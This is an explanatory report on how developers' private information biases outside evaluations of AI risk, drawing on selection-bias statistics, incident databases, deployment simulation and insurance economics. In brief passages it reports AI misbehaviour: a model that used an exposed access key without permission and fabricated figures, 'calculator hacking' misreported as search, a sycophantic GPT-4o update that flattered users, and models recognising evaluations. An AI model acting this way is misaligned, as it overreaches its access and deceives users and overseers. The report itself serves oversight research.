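# Correcting evaluations of AI risk for developers' private information

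## What developers know about risk that evaluators do not

An evaluation of AI risk estimates how likely an AI system is to cause harm, and how much. The developer, the company that builds the system, does part of this work before deciding whether to release it. Outside evaluators, who include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, independent testing groups, academics, regulators and insurers, do the rest. The developer has evidence that they lack, because it has watched the system through training, has run tests that it may never publish, and has often let its own staff use the system for weeks. The developer's *private information* is what it knows about the system's risk that outside evaluators cannot observe.

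Developers' private information can bias estimates of AI risk because developers can use it to decide which systems to release. If a developer releases the systems it trusts and withholds those that worry it, the released systems will have a better safety record than the withheld ones would have had. An evaluator who uses that record to estimate the risk of the withheld systems will underestimate it. Statisticians call this kind of error selection bias, and most of the tools for correcting it come from other fields, such as the study of wages, bank loans and bail. For AI, the unit of analysis is the *candidate system*, meaning an AI system or update that a developer could release, whether or not it does.

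### Who decides, and what each side sees

The developer decides whether to release a candidate system to everyone, release it with some abilities blocked, offer it to a few chosen customers, use it only in-house, or shelve it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries, found no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before release. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the system did on internal tests, and they leave much of this unpublished. They withhold some of it for ordinary reasons, such as trade secrets and security. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

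Access before release usually gives evaluators only a limited view of a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers can often only send queries and read the answers, often cannot verify the technical information they receive, and have days rather than weeks to do the work. The testing group Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

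People who rely on public documents have even less information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. When results are missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer never ran the tests, ran them and passed, or ran them and disliked the results. Disclosure is not clearly improving either. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, compared with 58 the year before. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because they had changed the indicators and added new companies, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used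 to disclose.

Systems that a company runs only in-house are the hardest for evaluators to observe. User reports, press coverage and researchers' tests reveal information about a public product whether or not its maker wants them to, but internal systems produce no such evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) concludes that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. Laws that California and New York passed in 2025 require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use, but the summaries do not include the underlying data, and neither law provides a way to verify them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that neither the California law nor the European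 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies which facts about internal systems a developer should disclose.

Developers also influence how much evidence about risk exists. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to argue that firms often control how risk evidence is produced and shared, and may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort it. A developer can choose which test scores to publish, or choose not to run a test at all. The two choices have different statistical effects, because a developer that never ran a test has no private information from it to act on.

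### Documented cases

The clearest case of a developer acting on private information is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely because of this ability, Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work. It published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Some outsiders, including government bodies, had also tested the model. According to a footnote, Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, so an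 evaluator could not have deduced the decision from that policy.

A developer can release a model while restricting access to some of its abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

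In the most recent case, on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This secrecy has an obvious security justification, but it leaves outside evaluators without evidence about what unreleased systems can do.

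OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what OpenAI knew before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the testers' impressions, and launched the update. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

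OpenAI thus held private information and released the system anyway. Private information distorts the record of released systems only to the extent that developers act on it when deciding what to release, so a warning that the developer overrules does not change which systems reach the public. Four cases cannot show how far release decisions follow warnings across the industry, particularly since all four became public because the developers chose to talk about them.

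### Selection that reweighting can and cannot correct

An evaluator can eventually record whether an incident followed a system's release, for example from an incident database, but a withheld system has no outcome to record. Data that include outcomes only for the cases a decision maker let through have *selective labels*. For example, a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it lent to.

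Selective labels are a limited problem if the evaluator can see everything that links release to risk. Suppose that a developer releases simple chatbots more readily than agents that can run code, but that its decisions within each kind are unrelated to risk. The evaluator can measure the incident rates among released chatbots and released agents, then average them using each kind's share of all candidates. This gives the correct incident rate for all candidates, provided that the developer released some systems of each kind. This situation is called *selection on observables*, meaning that release depends on risk only through variables that the evaluator has.

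*Selection on unobservables* is the harder case, where a developer's decision to release a model also depends on risk through variables the evaluator lacks. *Unobservables* are all the causes of a decision or an outcome that are missing from the evaluator's data. For example, a tester's unease about a model is an unobservable if it affects the decision but never appears in a published document. Reweighting cannot correct for this kind of selection because the evaluator has no data on the variables that would be needed to compute the weights.

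### An example with 1,000 candidate systems

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 candidate systems that the evaluator cannot tell apart. If the developer released them all, 100 (10%) would cause an incident.

Each system has two latent variables, R and H, which are numbers that the evaluator cannot see. R combines everything that inclines the developer towards release, and H combines everything that inclines the system towards an incident. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer releases a system when R is above 0, which is true of half of all systems. A released system causes an incident when H is above 1.28, which is true of 10% of all systems, released or not.

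The correlation between the unobservables that affect release and those that affect the outcome is ρ. Because the systems look identical to the evaluator, R and H consist entirely of unobservables, so ρ is the correlation between R and H. At ρ = 0 the developer's decisions carry no information about hidden risk, while at ρ = -1 the developer would rank the systems perfectly from safest to most dangerous. The example sets ρ at -0.6, so the developer tends to hold back the systems with hidden risk but makes many mistakes.

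Now let the developer loosen its rule and release every system with R above -0.84, which is 800 of the 1,000. Rounded to whole systems, the counts are these:

| Group of systems | Number | Incidents if released | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released under the present rule | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Added by the looser rule | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Withheld under both rules | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All candidates | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

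Under the present rule, the evaluator sees 500 released systems and 10 incidents, a rate of 2%. Applying that rate to the 500 withheld systems predicts 10 more incidents, but the true number is 90, or 18%. If the developer proposes to release only 300 more systems, the 2% rate predicts 6 more incidents, but the actual number is 30. Even under the looser rule, the evaluator sees 40 incidents among 800 systems, or 5%, which is a poor basis for predicting the risk of the last 200, of which 60 would cause an incident.

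### Selection in the other direction

Withheld systems can also be the safer ones. If ρ were +0.6, the same 1,000 candidates under the present rule would produce 90 incidents among the 500 released systems and 10 among the 500 withheld. An evaluator who judged the withheld systems by the public record would then think them nine times as dangerous as they are.

There are reasons to expect a positive ρ in some markets. Customers may pay for the same abilities that make a system risky. Anthropic observed that the skills that make Mythos Preview useful to defenders could also speed up attacks. Competition also makes a positive ρ more likely, since a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. Customers can also press for looser terms. Axios reported that when OpenAI restricted Astra, Anthropic was relaxing some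 of its own safeguards after complaints about how often its models refused requests.

The GPT-4o update is a small example of this mechanism. OpenAI believes that a new training signal based on users' approval helped make the model more agreeable, and users' approval in the trial then helped get it released. The model's agreeableness was a hidden trait that raised both the chance of release and the chance of harm. A developer can be both cautious and under commercial pressure, and ρ measures only the net effect of the two.

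### What the data can settle

The evaluator in the example does not know ρ. The visible facts, 500 releases and 10 incidents, are consistent with the world described above, where 10% of all candidates are dangerous and ρ is -0.6. They are equally consistent with a world where ρ is 0 and only 2% of candidates are dangerous.

An *instrument*, a variable that changes the chance of release and affects the outcome in no other way, can help tell these worlds apart. Suppose that a backlog in the developer's legal department delays launches in some months for reasons unrelated to risk. If the share of systems released rises from 50% to 80% in months without a backlog, and the incident rate among them rises from 2% to 5%, the developer must have been holding back riskier systems. If ρ were 0, the rate would have stayed at 2%. The evaluator has to leave the backlog out of the equation for incidents.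 This assumption, known as the *exclusion restriction*, fails if engineers use the delay to fix safety problems, because the backlog then changes the risk itself.

A quantity is *point-identified* when unlimited data of the given kind would determine its exact value, as it would for the incident rate among released systems. Without an instrument or further assumptions, the rate among all 1,000 candidates is only *partially identified*, which means that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a range of possible values. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 withheld systems could be dangerous, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. More records from released systems would let the evaluator measure the 2% more precisely, but the range would stay 50 percentage points wide as long as the developer withheld half of its candidates.

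## Choosing the quantity to estimate and the outcome data

"The risk of a developer's systems" can mean several quantities, which range from 2% to 18% in the running example of 1,000 candidates. An evaluator has to choose one before doing any statistics, because the choice determines whether the public record needs a correction.

| Question | Systems concerned | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| How risky are the systems already released? | 500 released | 2% |
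| How risky is everything the developer builds? | All 1,000 candidates | 10% |
| How risky are the systems that a looser rule would add? | 300 marginal | 10% |
| How risky are the systems that the developer withholds now? | 500 withheld | 18% |

A *marginal system* is one that the developer withholds under the present rule but would release under a slightly looser one. The marginal systems have the same rate as the full set of candidates only by coincidence, because their rate depends on how far the rule is loosened. If the developer added only the next 100 systems in its order of preference, about 7 would cause an incident, compared with 30 of the next 300. A regulator considering a looser rule needs the rate for the systems that the rule would add. The 18% would be too pessimistic, because it includes the 200 systems that would stay withheld.

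### When the released record is enough

The incident rate among released systems needs no correction for selection, because the evaluator can observe outcomes for exactly the systems in question.

A forecast for the next release needs no correction either, as long as the developer keeps the same release rule, has equally good information and builds similar candidates. Suppose it builds another 1,000 candidates and again releases the half it prefers. The new releases have passed through the same selection as the old ones, so 2% is the right forecast. An insurer that covers only released products could use this figure without knowing ρ.

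The forecast can fail even if the rule appears unchanged. Suppose the developer cut its testing so far that its decisions no longer tracked risk. It might still release 500 of every 1,000 candidates, but 50 of those 500 would cause incidents instead of 10, and an evaluator who watched only the share of systems released would not notice.

Correction is necessary when the developer changes its rule, as with the 300 marginal systems, or when someone else takes over the decision. A regulator without the developer's private information could only pick at random among systems that look identical, and would get 50 incidents from 500 releases. The 2% rate in the public record depends on the developer's judgement as well as its technology, and the regulator would lack that judgement. An evaluator also needs a correction to judge the withheld systems themselves, for example to decide whether the developer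 has been too cautious.

### Candidates, units and exposure

For any of these corrections, the evaluator needs a list of candidates that includes the ones the developer did not release. Public sources rarely provide one. OpenAI's website for system cards, which are safety reports on particular models, covers only deployed systems. Incident collections have a similar gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues failures by AI agents, using public disclosures. By its own account, it is not a sample of deployed systems or of the tasks that agents carry out, so evaluators cannot use it alone to calculate what share of agents fail.

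The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one candidate. A list of models would leave out updates such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Developers sometimes treat updates as separate units. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a system card for an October update to two existing models. Safeguard settings and customer groups can also distinguish candidates. When OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, it was in effect making two release decisions about one model, with different risks.

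Smaller units give the evaluator more data points, but the points are not independent, because updates to one model share many of its flaws. An evaluator who treats 20 updates to one model as 20 independent trials will be too confident in the result. Products from different companies can also fail together if they depend on the same model provider. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, over 80% of deployments depend on just three providers.

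Incident counts also need a measure of exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

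These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's published figures on its own users and models held for other companies' chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, they put the probability that use was rising while harm per conversation was falling at only 59%. Outside estimates of exposure like these can depend heavily on what a developer chooses to publish.

A withheld system has no public users, so its exposure is hypothetical. The evaluator has to specify an audience and a period, such as one year of general release, before asking whether the system "would cause an incident". Otherwise the evaluator might compare a withheld system's risk among millions of users with a released system's record among a few hundred.

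### From a harm to a database entry

The outcome needs the same definition for all candidates, but the best-known public databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from contributors, includes alleged harms and near-harms. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news articles, and it lists events that could plausibly lead to harm in a separate category, hazards. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. Some of the OECD entries are duplicates, because the monitor's software groups articles within a four-day window and later coverage of an old event can create a new entry.

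Both databases nevertheless miss most harms. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry:

- **Detection:** someone has to be able to notice the harm.
- **Attribution:** someone has to recognise it as an AI failure.
- **Recording:** someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive.
- **Disclosure:** the record has to reach a person who reports it.
- **Capture:** the database has to pick up the report.
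- **Scope:** the event has to fit the database's definition.

Losses at each stage multiply. If 70% of harms passed each filter, only about 12% would pass all six.

The filters let some kinds of harm through more easily than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user can spread online within hours, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes may never attract a complaint. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, databases built on media coverage also over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

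Developers have most control over the disclosure filter. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* covers six incidents that OpenAI published under a new framework for "misalignment reports". In one of them, a model used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it wanted and made them up. OpenAI was testing the models at the time, so outsiders had little chance of noticing the incidents. OpenAI also said it had been publishing such disclosures less often than it would like.

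Few laws require companies to report AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk, but does not require authorities to publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a few developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports.

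Self-driving cars allow a rare check on the public databases, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and it did not become significant when the series were shifted by up to six months to allow for slow reporting. When Abraham and colleagues used each series to classify months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the classifications agreed in 15% of months, against about 10% expected by chance. The two sources do not count exactly the same events, since news outlets rarely cover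 minor collisions. But an evaluator with only the database would have learned very little about when collisions rose or fell.

### Correcting for missing reports

Under-reporting is a second selection problem, because even among released systems the evaluator sees only the outcomes that pass the reporting filters. Suppose that only half of the 10 incidents among the 500 released systems reach a database. The evaluator sees 5 incidents and calculates a rate of 1%. Doubling the count restores the correct 2% for released systems but doesn't reveal the 18% rate among withheld ones. An evaluator who corrects only for the developer's private information starts from half the true rate for released systems.

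The evaluator therefore needs an estimate of the share of incidents that get reported. One option is to use the rate from a field with mandatory reporting, such as self-driving cars, although that rate may not apply to chatbots. Another is to estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists, a method known as capture-recapture. If one database has 6 of the incidents, another has 5, and 3 appear in both, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. This works only if appearing in one list does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other. AI incident databases draw on much of the same news coverage, which inflates the overlap. With 4 shared incidents instead of 3, the estimate would fall to 7.5.

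Reporting delays also distort comparisons between old and new systems, since a system released last month can look safe because its incidents have not been reported yet. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between event and report for the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. They correct for this by estimating the distribution of delays and adding the incidents that have probably occurred but not yet been reported. They then adjust for exposure and, where necessary, for surges in media attention.

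A constant reporting rate does not bias an estimate of a trend, because it cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. If reporting improves or press interest grows, the rate changes and no longer cancels. An evaluator with no credible estimate of the reporting rate can give a range instead. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes bounds that widen as the assumed share of unreported incidents grows. It also recommends obtaining private audit data from the organisations that deploy AI, as the most direct way to get the missing denominators. Trout and colleagues similarly propose that insurers pool their policyholders' incident data with public records.

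### Simulating deployment before release

Developers can avoid waiting for incident reports by estimating how a candidate model will behave before anyone outside uses it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. A separate automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders check real conversations so that the team can compare the forecast with the actual rate.

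OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, excluding business customers. The paper reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

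Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and 99% or more of those from conventional tests as evaluations.

The strictest test was on GPT-5.4, for which the team publicly registered its forecasts in advance. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

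Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, the model before it, but on the registered measure it did not. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average. In 6 of 9 categories, it beat forecasts based on OpenAI's usual test prompts, which are chosen because they caused trouble before. They do not treat this second result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

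The previous model's rates were good predictors, which fits the earlier point that past releases are a good guide to the next one when little changes. Simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. It forecast more accurately than the previous model's rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by at least 1.5-fold.

Some errors were much larger than the median. The largest was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been a better guess. The team traces most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product, and estimates that with a perfect replica the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. If that estimate is right, reducing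 these errors is largely an engineering problem, although nobody has yet shown such accuracy on a new release.

OpenAI has since extended the method to agents by having a second model imitate the responses of the tools an agent calls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its model Sol.

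### What outsiders can do with the method

Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's conversation logs, so the team also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The mean error was 2.44-fold with 100,000 of these conversations, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. Large misses pull both means above the median. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports far worse results for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and few resemble the long tasks with tools that agents now do. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty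 about three times worse.

Deployment Simulation fills an important part of the information gap because it can produce outcomes for systems that never reach the public. In the running example, the developer could run it on all 1,000 candidates, including the 500 it withholds. It works best for misbehaviour that is common in ordinary use. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which excludes many of the catastrophic failures that regulators worry about most. It also counts bad replies rather than harms, and a bad reply may hurt nobody.

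The evidence for the method also has a selection problem. The team can check a forecast only if OpenAI releases the model, so the 1.5-fold error comes entirely from released models. Errors could be larger for a model that the developer withheld because of its new abilities, since users of an older model would rarely have asked for things that model could not do. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden jump in what models can do.

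Even with WildChat, an outsider can test only models that the developer lets them query, and has to trust the developer's report of results from private logs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on simulation forecasts, but a developer that kept such forecasts to itself would have more private information. Its release decisions could then follow risk more closely, which would move ρ towards -1 and make the record of its released systems an even worse guide to the withheld ones.

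## Testing whether developers act on private information

An evaluator who suspects that a developer holds back its riskier systems can test for this before trying to correct for it. The standard test comes from insurance, where customers often know more about their own risk than the insurer does. If people who expect an accident buy more cover, then people with more cover should have more accidents than the insurer would predict from its data. *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2000) turned this prediction into what economists call the positive correlation test.

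For AI, the developer corresponds to the customer, the evaluator to the insurer, and release to insurance cover. A cautious developer releases its riskier systems less widely, so its private information would produce a negative correlation between release and incidents, rather than the positive one expected in insurance.

### The procedure

The basic test needs two facts about each customer, namely whether they bought comprehensive cover and whether they made a claim. It has four steps:

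1. Estimate each customer's probability of buying comprehensive cover from everything the insurer sees, such as age, occupation and type of car.
2. Estimate each customer's probability of making a claim from the same variables.
3. Subtract each probability from what happened, counted as 1 or 0. The remainder, called the residual, is the part that the insurer's data do not explain.
4. Check whether the two residuals are correlated across customers.

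If customers have no relevant information that the insurer lacks, the residuals should be uncorrelated. Chiappori and Salanié estimated the probabilities with probit models, which convert a weighted sum of variables into a probability using the normal curve. They also fitted both equations together in a bivariate probit model, which directly estimates the correlation between the unobserved factors.

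*Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance* (Chiappori, 1999) describes a version that needs no probit model. The researcher sorts customers into cells of people who look identical to the insurer, then uses a chi-squared test in each cell to check whether cover and accidents are independent. With either version, the researcher has to compare customers whom the insurer would treat alike. A researcher who leaves out something the insurer knows, such as a driver's past accidents, will mistake shared information for private information.

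### French car insurance

Chiappori and Salanié applied the test to a 1989 survey of French car insurance. They kept only drivers who had held a licence for three years or less, because insurers had little history on them. To their surprise, the correlation was close to zero.

One possible reason was that their models were too simple. They had used about 50 explanatory variables and had assumed that the correlation was the same for all drivers, so positive and negative correlations in different groups could have cancelled out. Maliar and Salanié (2024), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, therefore returned to the same survey with more flexible methods. They used 6,333 drivers who had held a licence for a year or less:

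| Cover | Drivers | With an at-fault claim | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 2,335 | 132 | 5.7% |
| Third-party only | 3,998 | 302 | 7.6% |

These raw rates are not enough to answer the question, because the two groups differ in ways that insurers can see. The eight variables that insurers considered most important define more than 2 million possible combinations of driver and car, too many to compare one by one. Maliar and Salanié trained a neural network to predict each driver's cover and claims, then averaged the estimated correlations between the two within groups, such as drivers whose cars were the same age. The averages all fell in a narrow range around zero, and no sizeable group showed a clear positive correlation. Two other machine-learning methods gave similar results.

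Results in other markets vary. *Multidimensional Private Information, Market Structure and Insurance Markets* (Fang and Wu, 2016) cites an Israeli car insurer whose new customers had more accidents if they chose a low deductible, and so more cover. It also cites American buyers of Medigap, a private supplement to public health insurance, who spent about $4,000 less on medical care than people without it. An evaluator of AI should likewise look for a correlation in either direction, since commercial pressure can make ρ positive.

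### When caution hides private information

Customers may have private information even when the correlation is zero. The best-known example comes from *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (Finkelstein and McGarry, 2006), a study of American insurance for long-term care, such as nursing homes. The study followed 5,072 people, aged 78 on average, from 1995 to 2000. At the start, 11% had the insurance, and 16% entered a nursing home during the five years.

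Finkelstein and McGarry found a residual correlation of -0.047 after controlling for the insurers' own prediction of each person's risk. If the true correlation were zero, chance would produce a value at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. By the usual test, therefore, these customers had no private information.

But the survey had also asked people in 1995 how likely they were to move to a nursing home within five years. Among people with the same predicted risk, those whose answer was 10 percentage points higher were 0.4 points more likely to enter a home and 1 point more likely to have insurance. People therefore knew something about their own risk that the insurers did not, and this knowledge was related to whether they bought insurance.

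Finkelstein and McGarry attribute the missing correlation to a second kind of private information. Some people buy long-term care insurance because they are cautious, and cautious people tend to stay healthier. People who always wore a seat belt were 4.8 percentage points more likely to have the insurance and 3.1 points less likely to enter a nursing home. Wealthier people were also more likely to be insured and less likely to enter a home. These low-risk buyers offset the high-risk ones, so buyers as a group looked no riskier than non-buyers.

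A developer's caution and its commercial motives can offset each other in the same way, bringing ρ to zero even though the developer knows a great deal. In the normal model of the running example, only the net correlation matters, so an evaluator could then safely apply the released systems' incident rate to the withheld ones. But ρ would turn negative if a competitor dropped out and commercial pressure eased, even if the developer's knowledge stayed the same.

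Finkelstein and McGarry also propose a test that can detect private information when motives offset each other. The researcher looks for a characteristic that the insurer does not use but that predicts both how much insurance people buy and their risk. An evaluator of AI could use internal test results that a developer publishes long after launch. If they predict both how widely the developer released its systems and which ones caused incidents, the developer's decisions were related to information that the evaluator lacked at the time.

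### Asking for a forecast

People's stated beliefs are useful even if they are inaccurate. In *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, Hendren (2013) tests only whether these beliefs improve a prediction made from public information. If everyone reversed the scale, saying 90% when they meant 10%, their answers would predict the outcome just as well. Hendren has to assume that people's answers can predict their losses only through what they know.

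Hendren used the same nursing-home question with a larger sample and reached a different explanation from Finkelstein and McGarry's. He used insurers' internal guidelines to identify people they would refuse to cover, such as those who had had a stroke. People's answers clearly predicted whether they would enter a nursing home only in this group. His measure of private information was the average gap in risk between a randomly chosen person and the people at higher risk. The answers implied a gap of at least 3.6 percentage points among people insurers would refuse, 22.5% of whom entered a home within five years. Among people who could buy the insurance, the estimate was 0.5 points and not statistically different from zero. Hendren concludes that insurers had already turned away the people with private information, which would explain the missing correlation without any role for caution.

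The same could be true of AI. A developer may have little to add to the public evidence about an ordinary chatbot but know a lot about a system that did something alarming in testing. If it withholds most such systems, tests on released systems will find little private information.

To use this approach, an evaluator could ask the developer to file a probability of an incident for every candidate before deciding on release. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 show that a developer can make such commitments in advance. The evaluator would then run two regressions, both controlling for its own data:

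- **Does the forecast predict incidents?** If so, the developer has private information. Only released systems can contribute to this regression.
- **Does the forecast predict release?** If so, the developer's decisions follow its private information. All 1,000 candidates in the running example can contribute, because this regression needs no outcomes.

The second regression matters because a developer can know about a risk and release the system anyway, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A developer could also defeat the test by filing the same forecast for every system. A positive result is therefore much more informative than a null one.

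### Selection or changed behaviour

A correlation between cover and accidents can also arise because drivers take less care once they have full cover, since an accident then costs them less. Economists call this moral hazard. Chiappori notes that data from a single point in time usually cannot distinguish it from riskier drivers choosing more cover.

How widely a developer releases an AI system can likewise change the system's risk. General release exposes it to careless users and attackers, while limiting release to trusted customers may prevent many incidents. The added exposure would raise the incident rate under general release and could hide a developer's habit of releasing its safest systems most widely. Close monitoring after a general release would instead make widely released systems look safer than they were when the developer decided how to release them.

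Random assignment would solve the problem, since it breaks the link between a system's hidden risk and its level of release. Unusual rules sometimes help too. In France, young drivers whose parents had good records paid lower premiums, and their premiums rose less after an accident. If incentives were the main influence, these drivers should have had more accidents. Chiappori and Salanié found that they had slightly fewer, which suggests that the discount had gone to better drivers.

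For AI, an evaluator could use outcomes that the release decision cannot affect. If a developer ran the same simulated deployment on every candidate model before choosing each model's level of release, differences in the results could not come from users or later monitoring. But the evaluator would need access to those results.

Economists have also tried to separate the two effects with more elaborate models. Sugawara and Omori (2012), in *An Econometric Analysis of Insurance Markets with Separate Identification for Moral Hazard*, replace the single correlation with two coefficients, one for the effect of insurance on accidents and one for the reverse. In American dental insurance, they found both moral hazard and a tendency for lower-risk people to buy cover, a combination the standard test had missed. Their model makes the strong assumption that customers can predict their own accidents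 exactly.

### Correlations created by the model

A bivariate probit can report a correlation between unobservables when there is none. In *The Anatomy of Dependence in Multivariate Ordered Choice*, Komarova and Matcham (2026) explain that the standard model attributes any link between two decisions to correlated unobservables, even if the link exists because having insurance leads people to use more health care. Their model lets the threshold for one decision depend on the other. Applying it to American health insurance, they found mostly moral hazard and very little selection of riskier people into insurance, although they measured cover only as a yes-or-no variable.

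Leaving out a variable, or giving it the wrong mathematical form, can have the same result. In a separate example, a developer releases 800 systems, half of them chatbots with a 1% incident rate and half of them agents with a 9% rate. It gives general release to 300 of the chatbots and 100 of the agents, and limited release to the others. General release then produces 12 incidents among 400 systems (3%), and limited release produces 28 among 400 (7%). An evaluator who did not control for the type of system would infer that the developer had private information, even though each type has the same incident rate under general and limited release.

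Chiappori describes a study of a car insurer in the US state of Georgia, in which Puelz and Snow found that drivers who had accidents had tended to choose more cover. Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse then added each driver's accident risk, as predicted from public information, to the analysis. Actual accidents no longer had a significant effect on choice of cover, so the original correlation may have come from the form of Puelz and Snow's model.

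Chiappori considers a null result less vulnerable to errors in the model, because such an error would have to cancel a real correlation almost exactly. This argument doesn't cover offsetting motives, which can remove the correlation from the data themselves.

### Using degrees of release

The positive correlation test cannot work when a developer chooses only whether to release or withhold a system. The evaluator sees outcomes only for released systems, so there is no variation in release to correlate with incidents. Insurance researchers avoid this problem because they can see accidents among customers with little cover as well as those with a lot.

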